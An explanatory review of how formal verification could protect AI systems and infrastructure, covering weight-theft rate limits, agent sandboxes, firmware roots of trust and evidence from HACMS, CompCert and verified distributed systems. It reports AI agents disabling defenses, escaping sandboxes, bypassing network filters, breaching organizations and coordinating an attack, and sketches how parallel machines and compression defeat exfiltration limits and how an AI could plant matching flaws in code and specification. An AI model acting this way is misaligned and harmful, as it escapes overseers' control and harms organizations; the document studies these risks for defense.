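Engineers can specify memory safety without describing the plant that the software controls, and proving it would rule out many attacks. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to errors in how programs handle memory. Claude's no-crash proofs are of this type, though they cover open-source libraries, not industrial control systems.

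Researchers have also verified some of the encryption code that protects data in transit. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes proofs that routines in an Amazon Web Services library use memory safely and produce the outputs that the algorithms' specifications require. The library's code closely resembles that of other widely used libraries. DeepMind's proof about Signal assumed that such components work, and proofs like these could justify part of that assumption.

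Older software is harder to verify because a proof needs an exact mathematical description of the programming language. COBOL is still common in government and finance, but it has so many versions that researchers in the 1990s said their description applied to only 40% of it, according to A Strange Attractor.

AI systems may also be less useful for industrial software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that large language models do best on programs that resemble their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects. They are probably worse at finding flaws in industrial control systems, but an attacker who knows the industry could make up for this by guiding the model. This unfamiliarity would presumably also make them worse at writing specifications and proofs for such software, so defenders can't count on progress with open-source libraries carrying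 over to it.

A proof about the latest version of a program doesn't help a plant that still runs an old one. Anthropic says that a large fraction of real-world harm from cyberattacks comes from publicly known flaws that only some users have patched. For users who haven't, a faster way to install updates could help more than a proof.

Even a fully verified network accepts commands from anyone with an operator's password. An attacker who steals the password, or persuades an employee to hand it over, can order every circuit breaker to open, and the software will carry out the order because it is a valid command.

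A controller could reject any command that would push equipment past its physical limits, whoever sent it. Engineers could prove that it always does so if they had an accurate model of the equipment, as with the chemical tank. But some harmful commands stay within those limits. For example, cutting off a city's power on a winter night could endanger residents without damaging any transformer.

### Theft of model weights

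Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards, which could make it easier to use for weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Priorities* describes weights as priority targets for foreign intelligence services.

The agenda proposes verified network equipment that limits how much data a machine or AI agent can send outside. This is easy to specify, and weights are large enough for the limit to matter. If the weights take up $W$ gigabytes and at most $r$ gigabytes can leave per day, then stealing them over the network takes at least:

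$$T = W / r$$

A model the size of Llama-3.3-70B takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If outbound data were limited to one gigabyte per day, a thief would need at least 140 days to steal the model, which would give the developer time to notice.

A thief might compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, losing some quality, and then need only 35 days to steal them. If the limit applied separately to each of 100 machines and the thief controlled them all, stealing the compressed weights could take less than nine hours. The proof for each machine would still be correct, but the developer would have needed a limit on the machines' combined traffic.

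A public chatbot also has to send a lot of data to its users. If it wrote 100 million two-kilobyte replies a day, it would send 200 gigabytes daily, which is more than the size of the weights. A limit on total traffic that allowed the service to work would therefore be too loose to prevent theft. It makes more sense to put a strict limit on the machines that store the weights and a separate limit on those that send text to users.

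According to the agenda, verification may be easier for AI that companies use internally, because a company controls more of the equipment and can inspect its own traffic more freely than a cloud provider can inspect its customers' traffic.

Hypervisors, which keep separate virtual computers on one machine from reading each other's data, also stand between an attacker and the weights. A Strange Attractor gives a rough way to estimate the cost of verifying one. The limited data suggest that the effort grows with the square of the amount of code. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines and took 20 person-years, so a program with $n$ lines would take:

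$$20 \times \left(\frac{n}{10{,}000}\right)^2 \text{ person-years}$$

| Software | Lines of code | Person-years at seL4's rate | If AI makes the work 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, which runs virtual machines at Amazon | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux | 150,000 | 4,500 | 45 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 3.2 million |

These figures depend heavily on one project and leave out the effort of writing specifications. A Strange Attractor predicted that AI would make the work three to ten times faster over the next few years. That now looks too cautious for some tasks, given how quickly DeepMind's agents verified Signal's library. But even a hundredfold speed-up would not make it practical to verify all of Linux if the effort grows this fast. It is more realistic to verify a small hypervisor and use it to isolate an ordinary, unverified operating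 system.

*AI Security Priorities* lists data limits and verified hypervisors as projects still to be done. It ranks two related defenses above formal verification: hardware that keeps weights encrypted or isolated while a model runs, and a tamper-resistant module that stores the weights. These priorities overlap with formal verification, because proofs could help show that such devices work as designed.

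Insiders may not need to break any of these defenses. The agenda cites a former Google engineer who was convicted of economic espionage and theft of confidential AI technology. Even software that enforces access rules perfectly will let an employee copy weights if that is part of their job.

A company could require two people to approve every transfer and prove that the software enforces this rule. A thief would then need an accomplice, a second stolen password or a way to deceive an approver. The proof would not cover a copy held by a partner company with weaker security.

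### AI agents outside their environment

Developers often run AI agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agents can reach. WaVe shows that engineers can verify that one kind of sandbox contains malicious programs. Properties can also apply to a whole network of agents. In a simple example from the agenda, agent A may communicate with agent B but not with agent C. Operators can specify many such rules precisely, and researchers are working on proofs that agents take only permitted actions.

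These limits matter even when an agent has no plan to escape. *AI Security Priorities* cites research by Irregular in which agents working on harmless tasks exploited vulnerabilities and disabled security defenses when they met obstacles, although nobody had told them to do anything malicious.

Developers are also trying to make their models less inclined to leave a sandbox. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 less inclined to do so in controlled tests. This is encouraging, but the model is also better at finding vulnerabilities. A model that rarely tries to escape could still succeed often when it does try, so the quality of the sandbox still matters.

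A proof can prevent an incident only if it covers what went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Proving the sandbox's code correct would probably not have helped, because correct code would still have enforced the wrong settings. A proof about the settings might have helped, such as an automatic check that a test network has no internet connection. Operators would have to repeat the check after every change to the network.

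An incident at OpenAI in September is harder to classify. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. If the filter failed to enforce its rule, trying to prove its code correct would have exposed the flaw. If the rule didn't cover the channel the agent used, the filter could have enforced the rule correctly and still let the agent through.

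In the largest of these incidents, OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

The agents should have had no way to reach an outside company, and no way to communicate with each other except through approved channels. Engineers can specify both properties, and the agenda proposes verified limits on how much information agents can pass through shared equipment. But proofs about each agent's sandbox wouldn't be enough if the agents could all write to a shared service that the proofs didn't cover.

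An agent with excess permissions can do damage without breaking through any barrier. The agenda recommends giving each agent a temporary identity with only the permissions its task needs, instead of all the permissions of the person who started it. A proof can show that the software enforces the list of permissions, but someone has to keep the list short. The agenda also warns that security measures must not prevent productive work, since organizations will use agents widely anyway. People under pressure to get work done could therefore make the lists longer.

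| Cause of an incident | What would address it |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the sandbox or filter | A proof about its code |
| Misconfiguration | A proof about the settings, repeated after each change |
| Excess permissions | Fewer permissions, with a proof that the software enforces them |

An agent in a perfect sandbox can still persuade a person to act for it, or do harm in the systems it is allowed to use. For example, an agent that manages a company's cloud servers may need permission to delete them. The agenda also proposes verified audit logs that record every action. These could help people quickly find out what an agent had done, but an irreversible action might already have caused a disaster.

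### Hardware that enforces limits

A device that enforces a limit on AI training is only as trustworthy as its firmware, the software built into it. If a state could secretly replace the firmware, the device might report compliance while training continued past the limit.

A root of trust is a small part of a chip that checks other software before letting it run. Its most important property could look like this:

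$$\forall f:\ \mathrm{Run}(f) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Signed}(f) \land \mathrm{Report} = h(f)$$

The chip must run firmware $f$ only if an approved organization has signed it, and must report the correct fingerprint $h(f)$, a short code calculated from the firmware. The signature requirement keeps out unauthorized firmware, and the fingerprint lets an inspector confirm which version is running.

Engineers have already proved a lot about the processors inside some roots of trust. Ibex is the main processor core in OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. Design & Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* describes proofs about a version of Ibex with extra memory protection. The nonprofit lowRISC then adapted those proofs for the regular version. The proofs hold however long the processor runs, whereas many hardware proofs cover only a limited number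 of steps.

lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* explains how to run the proof with free tools. This could matter for a treaty, because rival states could each check the result without relying on the other's software. lowRISC's engineers are also working on a larger processor. Ploix and van der Maas (2026), in *COSMIC verification*, presented an effort to prove CVA6-CHERI correct from end to end.

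However, a correct processor will run faulty firmware exactly as written. This matters for Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists authorizing firmware updates among Caliptra's main uses. In December 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let the root of trust run unverified firmware. A patch was available by then, according to Help Net Security.

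The flaw was almost certainly outside the proved part. Caliptra's documentation lists proofs for a circuit that performs elliptic-curve cryptography, a common method for digital signatures. It lists test coverage rather than proofs for the firmware and the read-only startup code.

Two public records from 2026 describe software flaws in Caliptra's update process. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026) describes startup code that could load firmware different from the firmware it had checked. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* describes a mistake in the firmware that handles updates for another controller on the chip. Neither record identifies its flaw as the one Anthropic reported, but the startup flaw is the closer match because it affects the root of trust's own firmware.

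The startup flaw would break both parts of the formula. The chip could run unsigned firmware while its report still gave the fingerprint of the approved version, so an inspector who relied on the report would see nothing wrong. OSV rates the flaw's severity as medium, and the attack isn't easy because the attacker must already control another part of the chip. But a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would own the chip and could have years to prepare.

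A proof about the startup code could have exposed this flaw only if its model allowed other parts of the chip to change the firmware after it was checked and before it was loaded. A proof that assumed nothing else could change the memory would have succeeded despite the flaw. WaVe's proof has a similar gap for files.

Flaws often occur in the unverified code that connects verified parts to the rest of a system. HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of connecting code. According to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, HACL*'s developers found errors in their specifications twice in nine years, while users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

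Startup code is a good candidate for more proofs because everything that loads later depends on it. The Hacker News' *Six New U-Boot Flaws Could Let Malicious Images Crash Devices* (2026) reports six flaws in U-Boot, a startup program used in home routers and in the management chips of data-center servers. Two could let an attacker run code before the device has confirmed that its software is genuine. Most of the faulty code had been in U-Boot since 2013 and remained through more than 50 releases.

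All six flaws arise while the program reads an untrusted file, so the relevant property is much like the one Claude proved for open-source libraries. Søndergaard and Jensen tried a similar approach on code modelled on OpenTitan's first startup stage in *Formally Verifying the Correctness and Safety of OpenTitan Boot Code using CBMC* (2021). Intel is also working to formally verify firmware, though Huang says in *From Benchmarks to Proofs* (2026) that no single approach is sufficient.

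A proof is especially valuable before manufacture if nobody can change the code afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* describes a flaw that affected devices will have for life. The flaw combines a hardware vulnerability with a mistake in how the firmware configures the chip. Separate proofs about the hardware and the firmware could miss this kind of problem if each assumed that the other part behaved perfectly, so the proof has to cover how they work together.

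Even then, firmware signed with a stolen key satisfies the formula, as does malicious firmware that an employee of the approved organization signs on purpose. A state could also open the chip and alter its circuits, or measure its power use to extract secret keys. An ordinary proof about the design would cover neither attack. The state could also train its model on undeclared chips, which no proof about the declared ones would reveal.

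## Do verified systems fail less often?

Every proposal to protect AI with verified software or hardware assumes that verified systems fail less often than ordinary ones. The evidence strongly supports this for the kinds of errors that a proof rules out. There is much less evidence about failures overall, because hardly anyone has built the same system with and without proofs and compared the failures. The best evidence, none of which concerns AI, comes from a staged attack on vehicles, a bug hunt in compilers, a review of three distributed systems and the service history of an air-traffic system.

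### Attackers against a quadcopter and a helicopter

HACMS, the American defense programme whose verified components withstood attacks on a helicopter, came closest to a field trial. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three phases of 18 months each. The aircraft were an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry up to two pilots. The ground vehicles were a small research robot and a self-driving heavy transporter, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

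A "Red Team" of professional attackers first had six weeks of unrestricted access to the unmodified vehicles, including their documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. DARPA says that the attackers soon controlled the Little Bird too, including its flight computer, although Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune to cyberattack.

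The engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that it had no memory errors and that it would drop any message that was malformed or came from an unauthenticated sender. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that reached the aircraft. The attackers had another six weeks and all the source code, but this time they couldn't break in.

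In a harder test during the second phase, the engineers used seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, to divide the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions. One held the verified code, which handled messages from the ground. The other ran ordinary Linux and an unverified camera application. The attackers started with full administrator access to the Linux partition. They destroyed the camera application during a flight, but they couldn't get out of their partition or disrupt the flight. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. Of all the tests in the record, the quadcopter test most resembles an AI sandbox, because the attackers were already inside the system and only the verified kernel contained them.

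It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the new one gained authentication along with a new processor, operating system and programming languages. Authentication might have stopped the original hijacking even without proofs. The rebuilt quadcopter also did slightly less than the original, with only about 80% of its satellite navigation in place.

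The trials were also few. Fisher and colleagues, who have ties to the programme, report three failed attempts to break in remotely, two against the quadcopter and one against the helicopter. A team with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. The partition test is more convincing than one would expect from these numbers, because the attackers started with a large advantage.

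*The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report by the attackers at Draper Laboratory, credits the engineers with an unprecedented level of security against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. Some came from specifications that didn't match what people wanted. An aircraft violated its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area. The attackers could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking poorly.

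Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which the programme had excluded from its scope early on. It also excluded attacks on hardware and attacks that needed physical access. Draper Laboratory adds that non-experts sometimes misused the verification tools and believed they had stronger guarantees than they did.

### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code and about 480,000 lines of proof. Its team estimated that design and programming took two person-years and the proof took 11. The team spent another nine on the tools and methods that made the proof possible, which is why people often say the proof took 20 person-years.

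The main theorem shows that the C code does what its specification requires. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces its access rules and that engineers can configure it to keep partitions from passing information to each other. Another proof links the C code to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The kernel is also fast, taking 227 processor cycles to send a basic message between programs, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel of the same family.

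A proof about software assumes that the processor behaves as the proof describes. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, exploit behavior that such descriptions usually leave out. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Another program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses, and infer data it has no permission to read.

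The seL4 proofs cover what instructions compute but not how long they take. Spectre can therefore leak one partition's secrets to another without contradicting any of the theorems. Proofs about what a program can change are more reliable against Spectre, because it only reads data. On an affected processor, a verified kernel needs countermeasures as much as an ordinary one does. For AI, this would matter more to a developer who wants to keep model weights secret than to one who wants to stop an agent from altering files.

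### Compilers under random testing

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports what may be the fairest comparison in this field, because it tests verified and unverified C compilers with the same tool.

Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs. Several compilers translate each program, and a script runs the results and compares their output. If one compiler's version prints something different from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single correct output, so the programs must avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined. Their output also can't depend on 52 others where the standard gives compilers a choice.

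One of the errors was in a version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux. When that version compiled a short function that tested whether 1 was greater than 255, the function returned true.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 previously unknown bugs that researchers reported over three years. Every compiler they tested, including some that companies use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a new release until they are fixed.

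CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program, also had bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts the number at 11. The bugs were in two unverified parts: the front end, which reads the source code, and the description of the processor. Some made CompCert silently produce wrong code. After these were fixed, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for more wrong-code errors and found none. They had found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

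Part of this difference could arise because CompCert attempts fewer optimizations. The programs it compiles run about 12% slower than those GCC produces at a common optimization setting, and a compiler can't make mistakes in optimizations it doesn't attempt. Csmith's tests also left out some important language features, such as decimal arithmetic, recursion and text strings. Still, simplicity alone is unlikely to explain why CompCert lacked a whole class of errors found in every other compiler.

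The pattern held for at least another decade. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that none of the problems found in CompCert by then were in the verified parts. Two were in front-end rules for unusual cases, and most were in the last step, which expands and prints the processor instructions. None came from the tool that turns the proved code into a running program.

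The same review says that CompCert releases have many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. That comparison is probably too generous to CompCert, because a large compiler with millions of users has more code that can contain bugs and more people to report them. But the evidence fits well with the review's main recommendation, which is that CompCert's developers should now concentrate on testing their description of the processor against real hardware.

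### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent when a server crashes or a message goes missing. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs when they reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs.

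| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed, even for a program that asserted something false |

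Of the 11 bugs in the connecting code, most came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk, and nine made servers crash or hang. Chapar needed every message to arrive exactly once, but it used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. A user might then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. In Verdi, a client could hide extra commands inside an ordinary request by including line breaks.

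The researchers demonstrated one specification bug by changing seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that ignores repeated requests. The verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that this wasn't a bug, because their idea of correctness had never required the system to carry out each request exactly once. People who build on such a system usually expect that guarantee, so they could easily assume the proof covered it.

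Even the verified code could fail in ways the proof didn't address. If one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code would run out of working memory and crash the group's lead server. The function's logic was correct, but nobody had proved anything about how much memory it needed.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the verified systems' protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, but found none. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol errors, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing total bug counts, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features and users.

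Jones (2017), a software engineer, argues in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods, to see which method gives more reliable software for the same resources. The study doesn't make this comparison, because nobody gave a second team the same time and money to test an equivalent system.

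The data from unverified systems also show how much depends on the choice of property. Suppose errors of one kind cause a fraction $c$ of all failures, and a proof removes a fraction $e$ of those errors without affecting anything else. Then:

$$\frac{\text{failures with the proof}}{\text{failures without it}} = 1 - c\,e$$

Of the 555 serious bugs in the year of bug reports, 12 (about 2%) were protocol errors, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. If each bug caused the same number of failures, even a perfect proof of the protocols would prevent only 2% of failures. But if memory errors cause 70% of security vulnerabilities, as A Strange Attractor reports, a proof that ruled them out could remove most of the vulnerabilities an attacker could use.

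Every bug counts equally in these percentages, so they understate the value of verifying a protocol. A protocol error can corrupt every copy of the data at once, while a fault in a management screen might inconvenience one administrator.

Such errors remain common in unverified systems. *Specula* (2026) describes an automated tool that builds formal models of existing software and searches them for violations. It found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in the core logic of 48 concurrent and distributed systems. The researchers had reported 89 to the developers, who had so far confirmed 68.

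### Service records and well-tested code

The studies above measure errors in code, but users experience failures in service. One of the longest published service records is for CDIS, an information system for British air-traffic controllers that the software company Praxis built in the early 1990s. Its engineers wrote a formal model of what the system should do and another of its network, then turned the main model into code in informal steps.

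The delivered air-traffic software had about 0.75 faults per thousand lines, close to a tenth as many as comparable systems. The work took no more effort than similar projects, and the system ran for over ten years with exceptionally little trouble.

That is an excellent record, but formal methods don't explain all of it. The engineers didn't prove that the code matched the model, so the benefit may have come largely from having to decide in advance what the system should do. Praxis was also an unusually careful company, whose projects might have gone better than average with any method. More generally, Pfleeger and Hatton (1997) observe in *Investigating the influence of formal methods* that people tend to consider evaluating a technology only after they have used it, when careful measurement may be impossible.

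Another British project of the period compared proof and testing on a single system, which avoids the problem of comparing systems built by different teams. Defense standards required formal methods, so its engineers wrote about 150 proofs for the specification and completed some 9,000 smaller proof tasks for the code. The specification proofs found faults more efficiently than the best phase of testing. However, the specification comes before the code, so these proofs were done while the easy faults were still there to find.

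Verification may make little immediate difference to software that is already in good condition. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to prove that basic components of the Rust programming language are free of certain dangerous errors. The effort has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did find some wrong results from one group of arithmetic operations, missing warnings, and incorrect documentation.

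The Rust researchers attribute the lack of vulnerabilities to good testing. They argue that the proofs are valuable mainly as a guarantee for inputs nobody has tried. That guarantee is useful, but it won't lower the number of known vulnerabilities. Google DeepMind's similar result for Signal fits the same explanation. How much a proof reduces failures depends on how many of the errors it rules out were present to begin with.

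### Where the remaining failures gather

In all these cases, errors of the kind the proof is meant to rule out become rare, and most of those that remain are in the specifications, the assumptions or the connections to unproved code. This is partly true by definition, because the verified part can't violate the proved property if the proof is valid and the tools work. The studies also provide evidence that the proofs and tools were usually good enough, and they show how much can still go wrong elsewhere.

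Fonseca and colleagues explain the benefit of verification as a double check. A verified component can violate its proved property only if the developers make one mistake in the code and a second, in the specification or the verifier, that hides the first. That combination is much less likely than a single mistake, at least when the mistakes are accidental.

The proof does not check the code that connects the verified part of a system to the operating system. It assumes that this code correctly matches what the verified part requires to what the operating system does. Verdi, for example, relied on each client request arriving whole, but the operating system may deliver a request in pieces. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code.

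The code where such bugs occur is often short. In the three distributed systems, the parts with bugs typically had only a few hundred lines. The researchers built tests for just these parts and the verification tools, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Someone with a limited budget would probably gain more from such tests than from proving another property of an already verified component.

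*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a similar gap between design and code in a platform for cloud applications. Verifying the specification couldn't reveal some bugs in the implementation, and the specification had errors that the implementation did not. The platform's engineers therefore recorded what the software did and checked whether the specification allowed it. They now repeat these checks automatically as the software changes, to keep it consistent with the specification.

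Specification errors can last for years because nothing fails when they occur. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined code that engineers had already verified and found significant bugs in its specifications. In one case, the engineers had replaced a function with a simplified stand-in to make verification faster, and a mistake in the stand-in hid a mistake in the specification. In others, the verifier never reached the final condition it was supposed to check. The check then passed automatically, as the bank-account theorem did when its conditions contradicted each other.

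Some systems are also much easier to specify than others. A correct compiler can be described in one sentence, as one whose output behaves like its input. Fisher and colleagues point out that nobody can describe a correct kernel so concisely, and give this as one reason seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. They say CompCert took three person-years, half the figure in some later accounts. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues called specification the new bottleneck in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012), more than a decade before AI systems began to write proofs on a large scale.

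### How far the record carries over to AI

This record covers ordinary programs. It supports claims about the software and hardware around an AI system but provides almost no evidence about proofs of a neural network's behavior. There is no comparable record for verified networks in service.

Even for ordinary software, the verified systems with a good record had several advantages, including their small size. In 2017 the most thorough methods could handle around 100,000 lines of code, and seL4 had a tenth of that. AI-written proofs already cover much more code, but that software has not been in use for long.

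The developers of seL4 and CompCert also designed them to be verified. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because the verifiers have to work out afterwards what it was supposed to do, and its programmers made no effort to keep the proof simple. Recent AI projects have mostly verified existing code. AI can handle a harder proof by working longer, but it can also guess the intended behavior wrongly and so write the wrong specification. The record suggests that specification errors already make up a good share of the errors that get past a proof.

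The verified core also had the advantage of changing slowly. AI companies update their software constantly, and a proof about last month's version may not apply to the current one. Automatically replaying the proof helps if the change is minor, but a new feature may need a new specification. None of the verified distributed systems ran several threads at once, but the servers that run AI models depend on multithreading.

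The people who did this work were also exceptional. A 2006 estimate put the number of experts in formal methods at fewer than 5,000 worldwide. Someone who can prove a kernel correct is probably also a careful programmer, which may explain part of the good record. AI now lets people with little training obtain a valid theorem about their software, and they could overestimate what it guarantees, as some users in HACMS did.

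The double check could also weaken if one AI system writes both the code and the specification, because a single misunderstanding could affect both. A system trying to get bad code accepted could deliberately put matching flaws in both.

The studies also don't measure resistance to a determined attacker for longer than a few weeks. A system with fewer bugs should fail less often by accident, but an attacker needs only one exploitable error and can look first in the specification and the connecting code, where errors are most likely. The HACMS attackers had six weeks at a time and couldn't touch the hardware. A state using its own chips to cheat on a treaty could take longer and tamper with the hardware.

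The inference is strongest for a small, stable barrier around something untrusted, such as a kernel that separates two partitions or a sandbox like WaVe. In HACMS, skilled attackers who controlled one side of such a barrier failed to get through. The inference is weaker for a large library that people wrote and AI later verified, although a proof that it can't crash still rules out errors that attackers often exploit.

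The evidence that verified systems fail less often is weakest for proofs that an AI system's actions are safe in the world. Verified programs tend to fail where they rely on an incorrect description of their surroundings. A compiler or a kernel relies on a description of its surroundings in only a few places, while a controller for a chemical plant relies on its world model at every step.

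## What evidence would show that verification makes AI safer?

AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to judge verification by counting the ones it prevents. If verification halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 years of records with verification and another 4,700 without it to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. The evidence has to come from smaller, more frequent events, along with reasons to think that those events are informative about the risk of catastrophe.

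### What a clean record can show

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this result the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 1%, and a bound of one in a million needs about three million such trials. If one trial fails, the one-in-a-million bound needs about 4.7 million trials.

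The trials also have to take place under conditions like those the system will face later. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this with the Mars Observer, a probe that lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

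The essay also warns against counting small successes as attempts at the larger problem. An army may fight many battles but get only one chance to win the war. Similarly, a sandbox that holds during a million ordinary tasks hasn't been tested a million times against an AI system that is trying to get out.

The rule of three also applies to tests of a proof's assumptions. If a mathematical description of a processor matches a real chip on three million random instructions, the two probably disagree on fewer than about one in a million such instructions.

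### A ladder of evidence

It helps to arrange the possible evidence as a ladder, from the easiest claim to establish to the one that matters most.

| Claim | What would show it | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The proof checks | Independent checkers accept it | Plentiful |
| 2. The specification catches known faults | It rejects programs with those faults | A few small tests |
| 3. The property holds in the deployed system | People run the code that the proof describes, under the conditions it assumes | Partial |
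| 4. Failures of that kind fall | Such errors are rarer than in comparable unverified systems | Good for a few small systems |
| 5. Total failures fall | Failures of all kinds become rarer and don't just move elsewhere | Weak |
| 6. A named route to catastrophe closes | Capable attackers or AI systems can't complete it by any means | None |

AI-written proofs now routinely reach the lowest rung of evidence. Whether they reach the next is harder to judge, because few people have tested their specifications. In one test, DeepMind's agents caught both of the bugs that had been deliberately put back into Signal's code. But with only two bugs, a process that misses 78% of similar bugs would still catch both about 5% of the time.

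Even a proof about compiled code may not apply to the deployed system. Tom's Hardware notes that DeepMind examined a compiled version of Signal's library with minimal scaffolding around it. Someone would still have to confirm that the app on people's phones contains the same code.

For AI models the problem is worse, because a customer can't tell which model a company is running. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. An outside evaluator could use such proofs to confirm that the public gets the model it tested. In the developers' test on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds, but serving the model this way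 took about 72 times the usual GPU time.

FlashProve's developers proved its protocol sound in Lean, but they don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Even if all three match, FlashProve can show only which model wrote a reply, not whether the reply was safe.

Most of the evidence that verification reduces failures comes from compilers, kernels and the HACMS vehicles, and it is much stronger for the errors a proof rules out than for failures overall. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) says that security as a whole still has holes, like Swiss cheese, even if one module is "in some sense cheddar".

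No result yet shows that verification has closed a route to catastrophe. Researchers could count the early steps of a route, which are more common than catastrophes themselves. For example, attackers have to break into a utility before they can black out a region. But halving the number of break-ins would not necessarily halve the risk of a blackout. Suppose 1,000 groups break into utilities each year and only ten of them, all working for governments, could cause a blackout. If verified gateways stopped 500 ordinary criminal groups and none of those ten, the number of break-ins would halve but the risk of a blackout would stay the same.

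A more direct test would be to hire expert attackers to attempt a whole route by any means they like. For instance, they could try to steal a file of random numbers as large as a model's weights, using bribery and stolen passwords as well as software flaws. Even if the attackers failed in all of ten such exercises, their true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, so a convincing case would also need an argument about why they failed.

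That argument is easier to make when a safety plan depends on few components. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* quotes an AI control researcher as saying "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot." AI control is the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems that may be working against their developers, and SSH is a program for logging in to remote computers. If a safety plan depends on one program, we can learn a good deal about the plan from evidence about that program.

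The studies described below are new proposals, except where they credit someone else. Their numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### Planting faults to test a specification

The cheapest study would test specifications by putting faults into programs. One team would write a specification for a program. A second team, without seeing the specification, would write altered versions of the program that each break a rule users care about. The researchers would then count how many altered versions the specification rules out.

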